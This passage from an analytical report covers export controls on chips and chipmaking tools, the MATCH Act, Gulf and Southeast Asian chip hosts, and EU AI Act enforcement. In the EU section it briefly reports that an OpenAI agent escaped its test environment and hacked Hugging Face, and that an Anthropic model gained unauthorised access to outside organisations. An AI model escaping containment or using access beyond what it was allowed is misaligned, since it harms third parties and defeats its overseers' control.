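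TSMC gave in fastest, after Washington acted without waiting for an allied government. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries made for Huawei with American equipment. TSMC immediately stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended deliveries by mid-September, although Huawei had provided about 14% of its revenue the year before. TSMC could not run its factories without American machines, and it soon sold the freed capacity to other customers.

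### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress want to use similar pressure on the toolmakers. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, or MATCH Act, in the House on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version the same month.

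Within 60 days of the bill's enactment, the Commerce and State Departments must list the chipmaking equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot produce in high volume at a comparable standard. They must also list the Chinese factories that warrant controls. Meanwhile, they must negotiate with every "allied supplier country", meaning any country outside the group of concern that makes such equipment, and ask it to stop selling the listed equipment anywhere in China and to stop supplying or servicing the listed factories. After 90 days, they must brief Congress on the talks and on incentives that might help.

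After 150 days, the departments must certify that every allied supplier country has adopted these controls or rules with the same practical effect, or else name the countries that have not. They can postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certify that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls and that the delay serves American security.

If an ally still refuses to comply, the departments must extend American jurisdiction to its equipment. The bill covers foreign-made goods that contain any controlled American content or a chip presumably made using American technology, so ASML's machines would be covered on either ground. The departments could also restrict the American parts inside the machines, which might be easier to enforce.

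Once an ally has matched the American controls, the departments may lift the controls they imposed on its exports. If the ally later weakens its own rules, the departments have 60 days to reimpose those controls. The Act expires five years after enactment.

These provisions make the threat more believable, because the administration would have to act even if it preferred to avoid a quarrel with the Dutch government. They only partly protect an ally that complies. An ally that matches the controls before the deadline escapes the new export rules, but if it matches them later, the departments "may" lift the controls and don't have to. The servicing rule is harsher. As the bill words it, a single ally's refusal would trigger an American licence requirement for servicing listed factories, whichever country the engineers came from, so Japan could comply fully and still face the rule because the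 Netherlands had refused.

The bill binds American toolmakers too, so allied companies have less reason to fear losing sales to them, as Komatsu did to Caterpillar.

Baumgartner softened the bill within three weeks, in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June he proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill through the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

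| Provision | Bill of 2 April | Committee substitute, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| Single waiver | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences to supply listed factories | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing listed factories | Licence needed, policy of denial | Licence needed, no set policy | Licence needed, no set policy |
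| Allies' part in drawing up the lists | None stated | None stated | Consultation |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years | Five years |

Allies would have at most 240 days under the first version, including the waiver, and 300 under the later two. A presumption of denial also leaves officials slightly more room to approve a sale than a policy of denial does.

The substitute removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etch machines, which carve deep, narrow holes in memory chips at very low temperatures. Tokyo Electron and California's Lam Research both make them, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The substitute kept the countrywide ban on DUV immersion machines, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports. It also kept the bans on supplying restricted factories belonging to SMIC and to the memory makers CXMT and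 YMTC.

The later versions are tougher in one respect, because they require Commerce to send is-informed letters to the chief executives of allied toolmakers, setting out their obligations and the penalties for violating them. All three versions exempt existing factories in China whose owners are headquartered outside the countries of concern, which protects the Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants from the bill's new bans.

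### Where the bill stands

As of 9 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. It is part of the negotiated defence bill for 2027, which neither chamber has passed in its final form.

Congress passes a defence bill almost every year, and legislators often attach to it measures that might otherwise stall. By mid-July senators were planning to add the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the Senate version, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The House passed its version on 22 July. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes some of the late support to criticism of Nvidia's chief executive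 and doubts about whether the company had complied with export law.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish digest that draws partly on the South China Morning Post, reports that the text includes the MATCH Act and presses allies to stop servicing machines in Chinese chip factories. On the morning before the release, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) quoted Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, as saying that the Act was too broad and might miss the bill. His forecast was out of date once the text came out, but Congress could still remove the provision or fail to pass the bill.

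*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the House Rules Committee was due to consider the defense bill on 9 December and that the House could vote that week. The Senate would then have to pass the same text and the president sign it. Negotiators may have changed the deadlines and licensing terms since June.

### What Europe objects to

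The Dutch government has opposed the bill since the spring. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied against it in Washington in June. In November the government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma left for Washington again on 9 December. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. His government says it should decide what Dutch companies export. ABC News reports that other European countries support him, and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, says allies should agree export restrictions through consultation.

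ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. This is plausible, but China was already spending heavily to develop its own, and ASML has sales to protect.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The research firm Morningstar estimates €5 billion to €7 billion, or 15% to 21% of the company's 2025 sales, but thinks demand is strong enough for ASML to redirect most of those sales to other customers. If Morningstar is right, complying would cost ASML far less than either estimate, at least while the AI boom lasts. Even then, the Dutch government would lose control over part of its trade policy.

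The EU could respond with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The MATCH Act appears to qualify, because it would impose American controls on Dutch companies unless the Dutch government changed its export rules. The US government would probably reply that it is protecting its own security and regulating its own technology.

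The European Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. The member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide, by a qualified majority, whether the measure counts as coercion. If they decide it does, the EU tries to negotiate before it retaliates. It can then raise tariffs, exclude American companies from public contracts, or restrict services, investment and intellectual property rights. The first two stages could take about six months. That is longer than the 150 days in the original MATCH Act but shorter than the 240 days in later versions, so under the later versions the EU could decide whether the measure was coercion before the American controls took effect.

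It is less clear that member states would vote to use the EU's anti-coercion instrument. France has been among the keenest to use it, and President Emmanuel Macron called for it in January 2026 after Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his claim to Greenland. Trump dropped the threat within days, before the EU had to decide. In a trade war over ASML's sales to China, exporters in Germany or Italy would have to accept losses for the sake of a Dutch company.

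The EU could also add the MATCH Act to its Blocking Statute, but the statute did little to keep European companies in Iran. The Dutch government could threaten to withhold EUV machines from American factories, which would hurt Intel and Micron badly. But ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, so Washington could respond by halting production of the machines.

The bill's supporters reply that diplomacy has had years to work. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* credits American efforts since 2022 with "some success" in aligning the Dutch and Japanese rules, but American toolmakers say competition is still unfair. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, argues that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors, and that China evades restrictions on particular buyers through front companies. Countrywide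 bans would make front companies much less useful.

The supporters are right that the gap has lasted a long time, but the allies are only partly to blame. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the United States has not substantively updated its own controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024. The Trump administration has considered loosening some of them. Allied governments had few new American rules to match and could reasonably wonder whether Washington would keep the existing ones.

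### Retaliation from Beijing

Allies also have to consider how China might respond. In 2024 Toyota reportedly warned Japanese officials that Beijing could cut off minerals that carmakers need if Japan restricted chipmaking equipment further. When senators moved to add the MATCH Act to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

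The Netherlands had already faced Chinese retaliation over Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It produces many of them in Europe, but a plant in southern China cuts up and packages most of its output.

The Commerce Department put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025, according to documents a Dutch court later released, American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to avoid similar treatment. On 29 September Commerce extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which covered Nexperia.

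The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself the power to block important decisions at the company. A court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang soon afterwards. Karremans said he had acted because of serious mismanagement and a risk that technology and production would leave Europe, and he denied that Washington had pressed him. The timing makes American influence look likely, but Dutch officials also had their own concerns about how Zhang ran the company.

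On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Within weeks carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America warned of shortages, and Honda cut production at some of its North American plants. The chips cost very little, but the carmakers could not quickly approve replacements.

Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed a wider trade truce. Washington suspended its new ownership rule for a year, and China began allowing exports of Nexperia's chips for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after he issued it. The court's suspension of Zhang remained in force, and Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations kept fighting over supplies.

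China thus got the Dutch government to back down much faster than the United States usually had. Carmakers could not easily replace the chips, and each week without them threatened to stop more assembly lines. The United States did not protect the Netherlands from the retaliation. It negotiated with China without the Dutch and, as part of the deal, dropped the rule that had helped start the dispute. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the Dutch government will have to weigh the harm from American controls on ASML against the risk that China will retaliate in a similar way.

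## States that host American chips: the Gulf and Southeast Asia

The United Arab Emirates and Malaysia want American chips but also trade heavily with China. They offer land, electricity and, in the Gulf, a great deal of money, but they lack the leverage the Netherlands has from making machines that American chip factories cannot do without. Their behavior is therefore a test of whether dependence without a close alliance is enough to make a state comply.

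### G42 and its Chinese hardware

The United States first tried to use a sale of fighter jets to loosen the Emirates' technical ties to China. It had agreed to sell the country F-35s in a package worth $23 billion, but worried about Huawei, which supplied equipment for Emirati mobile networks. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended the talks and kept Huawei. The same month they ordered 80 Rafale jets from France.

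In 2023 an Emirati company gave in to American pressure over chips. G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. It used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology firms. American officials pressed it over these ties, and in December its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 its investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

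In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Under security terms that the two companies worked out with the American and Emirati governments, G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud and remove Chinese equipment. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company could seek penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. American leverage over G42 therefore rested partly on a private contract, as it had with European compressor makers in 1982.

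The chips came slowly. By the end of the Biden administration, Microsoft had licences to bring chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s into the Emirates. In May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, the two governments announced a data centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Under preliminary terms reported at the time, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. The Emirates promised to guard against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

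G42 waited almost two years after Xiao's announcement for permission to buy on this scale. The delay probably helped Washington, because G42 had a reason to keep its promises while it was still waiting for most of its chips.

Chips probably worked better as leverage than the failed jet deal because replacing one company's servers costs far less than rebuilding a country's phone networks, and because the Emirates could buy good jets from France but could not buy anything like Nvidia's chips from China. It also helped that G42's chairman was one of the Emirati state's top leaders, so anyone else in government was unlikely to order the company to refuse. The concession was also narrow. Huawei stayed in the mobile networks, and in 2025 an Abu Dhabi university working with G42 released a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen.

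### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to replace such one-off bargains with a single system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the controls on AI chips and added a control on the weights of some advanced models. Officials had reportedly consulted Trump's incoming team, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The rule required licences worldwide but set very different terms for three groups of countries.

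| Group | Members | Supply of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost free |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Singapore, Poland and Switzerland | Capped |
| Countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran and others | Licences normally refused |

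Commerce set the caps in total processing performance, or TPP. This is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Each country in the middle group could import 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

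A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer did not count towards the cap. Companies that met American security standards could exceed it, and the biggest American cloud firms could place up to 7% of their computing power in any one of these countries. The caps therefore gave Washington bargaining power and rewarded hosts for letting American companies run the data centres.

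On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Commerce Department said the rule would burden American companies and sour relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) mentions protests from industry and allies. Poland and Switzerland had some cause to complain, since neither was an obvious route for chips to China.

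Trump was touring the Gulf that week, and the Emirati terms show that his administration preferred deals with individual countries to a general cap. G42 alone would reportedly get 100,000 chips a year, double what the rule would have allowed the whole country until 2027, not counting American companies' data centres there. Such a deal can win more concessions from a rich host than a general cap can. But other hosts could not tell in advance what they would get in return for good behaviour, and for 18 months no general system replaced the rule.

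### Renting instead of buying

Neither the Diffusion Rule's caps nor the older licences dealt well with Chinese developers renting American chips in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that cloud companies relied on advisory opinions that allowed data centres to rent out chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence.

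The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule Commerce released on 16 November 2026, narrows the gap. It took effect three days later. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual for a department's own regulation.

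Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company is therefore covered, even if it rents computing power in Malaysia.

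If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must apply for the licence. Commerce will judge applications case by case, so it can approve them with conditions.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips with the same rated speed as the H100, or about 32 million TPP. The threshold is low enough to cover a serious training run but still allows a good deal of ordinary business.

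Data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries must also carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes looking for direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. An honest operator can check a company register, but will find it much harder to discover that a customer registered in Singapore is buying for somebody else.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, are exempt, which spares TikTok and Chinese online shops. The exemption also makes enforcement harder, because a company can use much the same chips to rank videos and to train a language model, and only someone who can see the workload can tell which it is doing.

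Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because they already have their chips, Washington is threatening to restrict future deliveries. A growing cloud company will take that threat seriously, but one that has all the chips it wants for the next few years may not.

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are, because the Commerce Department thinks diversion is more likely there. But companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Gulf states are not on this list because earlier rules already covered them.

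The Bureau of Industry and Security also plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. Washington is thus asking Southeast Asian governments to enforce its rules on their own territory, where American inspectors cannot go without permission.

### Megaspeed

*What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (AsiaOne, 2026) says the cloud company was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between the company and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

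The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the official American account. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises that month and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation.

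Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List only in late November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) names seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which now need licences that Commerce will refuse by default. Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not allege that any had happened.

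Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says that inspections by Commerce, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia found no illegal transfers, and Nvidia says investigators debunked the claims in 2025 (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Singapore's police found too little evidence to charge Alice Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, and the government barred her from returning. Investigations into the company and six other people continue.

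Megaspeed is good evidence of weak enforcement even if every chip is where it should be. After two years, American officials could not say publicly whether billions of dollars' worth of chips had stayed where they were shipped. Malaysia's trade ministry announced only on 13 November 2026 that it was working with customs to learn whether Megaspeed's local unit had re-exported any, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Around the same time, Singapore charged an executive over purchases of 917 servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

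Informal pressure worked quickly. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed within about a month of the request for its records, well before anyone published an order.

### How many chips go astray

All totals for smuggled chips are rough because the trade is hidden. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the think tank CNAS in June 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. They worked largely from reported cases and had to judge how much smuggling went unnoticed. The estimate depends heavily on that judgment, which is why the range is so wide.

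In July 2025 the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade that at least $1 billion of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At the price it found, a little under $500,000 for eight B200s, that would buy about 16,000 chips. American prosecutors have documented less. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips that a smuggling network had exported or tried to export.

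Chip smugglers use the same general methods as smugglers of other goods: they buy through intermediaries, misstate the goods or the final user on paperwork, and ship through third countries.

Rented chips are harder to count because the rentals have mostly been legal and private, and only a handful of deals have been reported. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal described an Indonesian data centre with about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, for a Shanghai company to use. That is about seven times the new threshold. In March 2026 it reported that ByteDance was arranging to use some 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, which would match about 82,000 H100s by rated speed. Epoch AI's ownership figures imply that Chinese companies together owned the equivalent of roughly a million H100s at the end of 2025, so this arrangement alone would add computing power equal to about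 8% of that total.

Reported deals give a low estimate of how many chips Chinese developers rent, since a private rental becomes public only when someone talks to a journalist. However, they also count chips that a customer plans to use, which may be more than it ends up with. Renting has still probably given Chinese developers a meaningful amount of computing power without smuggling, and it kept them dependent on chips that Washington could still influence. The November rule denies them the chips but gives up some of that dependence.

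### Checking where a chip is

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips have some means of location verification before they are exported. Sellers would have to report promptly if they learned that a chip had been moved to an unauthorised place or tampered with.

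The bill does not prescribe a method, but the most discussed one uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns it with a cryptographic signature that no other chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor, just across the strait, but cannot be in China. A slow answer does not prove that the chip is far away, because networks are often slow.

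This would have quickly settled much of the argument about Megaspeed. It would not show who was using the chips, so the due diligence in the November rule would still be necessary. An owner might also tamper with the device, although doing that to thousands of chips would be laborious and risky.

The idea may put off customers more than smugglers. Nvidia has warned against putting back doors or remote off-switches in its products. The Act as introduced requires no off-switch, but in July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company to explain the supposed security risks of its H20 chip and cited American calls for location tracking. Host states may have similar worries after seeing Washington switch off Anthropic's models in June 2026. As of 9 December 2026 Congress had not enacted the bill.

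### Malaysia and its two suppliers

Supporters of selling chips to host states expect those states to keep complying with American demands, since a country that has built its data centres around Nvidia will not want to lose its supply. Sceptics expect that the more Washington uses this leverage, the more a sensible host will keep a Chinese supplier in reserve. Malaysia has dealt with both American and Chinese suppliers, and China is its largest trading partner.

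Malaysia hedged between Western and Chinese suppliers in its mobile networks. The Swedish firm Ericsson had built the country's first national 5G network. In 2023, American and European envoys warned the government about giving Huawei a role in the 5G system. Malaysia licensed a second network anyway, and its operator chose Huawei and another Chinese firm, ZTE, to equip it.

Malaysia quickly backed away from Huawei's AI chips. On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export law. Six days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend processors, alongside a DeepSeek model. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited this as proof that Chinese technology was spreading. Within a day the deputy minister's office had withdrawn her remarks, and the trade ministry described the project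 as a private venture without government backing. In July Malaysia began requiring permits, with 30 days' notice, for American AI chips leaving or passing through the country. In October it promised closer cooperation on export controls as part of a trade agreement with Washington.

The United States also put pressure on Malaysia through tariffs. Trump had threatened rates of 24% in April and 25% in July before settling on 19%, so Malaysia may have complied partly to keep selling gloves and electronics to Americans.

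Still, the quality and supply of Chinese alternatives could explain why Malaysia complied on AI chips but hedged on 5G. Huawei sells excellent mobile equipment in any quantity, but it had few AI chips to spare. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year, most of them for China. If this explanation is right, Malaysia will comply on chips for about as long as Huawei's shortage lasts, and Washington's other demands will do little to make it comply longer.

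Compliance had also cost Malaysia little income, because the permits apply to chips that leave the country, and a Malaysian data centre that rents to ByteDance earns money from chips that stay. Washington has now asked Malaysia to give up that income as well, and it put Malaysia on the list of risky countries even though the Malaysian government had tightened its controls as asked. A Malaysian official could reasonably conclude that cooperation brings little protection. American companies' data centres are exempt from the new country licence, which limits the harm to the economy as a whole but not to local firms with Chinese tenants.

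Those firms have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut their Chinese customers below the threshold, unless they do neither and assume they won't need more Nvidia chips. The Malaysian government will have to decide how closely to scrutinise the firms that do neither.

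## Rules enforced through market access: the European Union and China

American AI companies depend on foreign customers, much as Malaysia depends on American suppliers. The European Union has about 450 million inhabitants but no developer to match the leading American ones. If the EU can bind those developers, it is mainly because they want to sell to Europeans. China has strong developers and also sets conditions for foreign companies.

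### How the AI Act applies abroad

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. *Article 2*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the Act to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act also applies to a foreign AI system if someone uses its output in the EU. A company in San Francisco or Hangzhou can therefore come under the Act without an office or a server in Europe.

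Before selling a general-purpose AI model in the EU, a foreign developer must appoint a representative there. Article 54, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the representative to keep the technical documentation for ten years and answer the regulator's questions. The representative must resign and notify the regulator if it thinks the developer is breaking the Act. Fines for general-purpose models fall on the developer, so having a representative gives the regulator an address and some documents but few assets to seize.

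The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office was due to gain the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and order the developer to reduce a risk or, in the worst case, take the model off the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes a transition period that gives developers more time for models that were on the market before August 2025.

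### Who signed the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and European companies such as Mistral among the signatories, but no Chinese company. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and accused the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was going the wrong way on AI (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

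The Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code, which limits the effect of refusing. Christoph writes that signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, and non-signatories more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that they had a choice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety frameworks before the Code existed, so their signatures are weak evidence that the EU changed how they work.

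### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. It asked a larger group about copyright, because many had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

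Two incidents that summer had made the security questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent, an AI system that acts on its own, escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that Brussels could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies.

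Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act can apply to a model that is still in development. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to that stage. An unnamed Commission official said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the European market. The dispute matters for any attempt to restrain training through market access. Even on the official's reading, the Act would probably not apply to a dangerous model that a developer trained abroad and used only in its own laboratories, unless the model escaped or went on sale in Europe.

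By early December the Commission had not announced a fine under these powers or ordered a model off the market. It may lack the staff to move quickly. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

American law can also stop companies from complying with European demands. In the spring the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and IAPP quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Under Lutnick's June order, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to show Mythos 5 to European officials. If the order had lasted into August, the company could have faced a European fine for withholding the model or American criminal penalties for supplying it without a licence.

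### Siri AI stays out of European iPhones

A company can comply with a rule by not selling the product it applies to. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would leave Siri AI, its new assistant, off iPhones and iPads in the EU. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access. Apple said the European Commission's interpretation of the law would force it to let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without proper safeguards. It had offered to build a secure channel for rivals and phase it in over 18 months, with Siri AI available in the meantime.

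The Commission refused. Regnier said that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching the product and that the company had simply asked for an 18-month exemption (ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026)).

Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Mac computers and its Vision Pro headset. The EU has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA but not those of the Mac and Vision Pro, so Apple could vary its product by device as well as by country. Bradford's first condition for the spread of European rules is a market too large for foreign companies to leave, but Apple kept selling iPhones in Europe and withheld one feature, which presumably cost it far less than leaving would have.

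Withholding a product also puts pressure on the regulator, because customers notice what they are missing. According to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026), Bloomberg's Mark Gurman thought in October that Apple was trying to influence Brussels and that a further delay of about five months was the best case. Apple's security concerns may still be sincere, since attackers can hijack an assistant that has broad access to a phone.

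Some of these absences are temporary. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) notes that Apple had held back its AI features there once before. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones. Meta has been more persistent. From 2024 it withheld rights to the image-reading versions of its Llama models from EU-based companies and individuals, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

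### Clearview AI

Apple has stores, staff and customers all over Europe, while Clearview AI, a New York company, has almost nothing there. Clearview collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, and sells police forces a tool that identifies faces.

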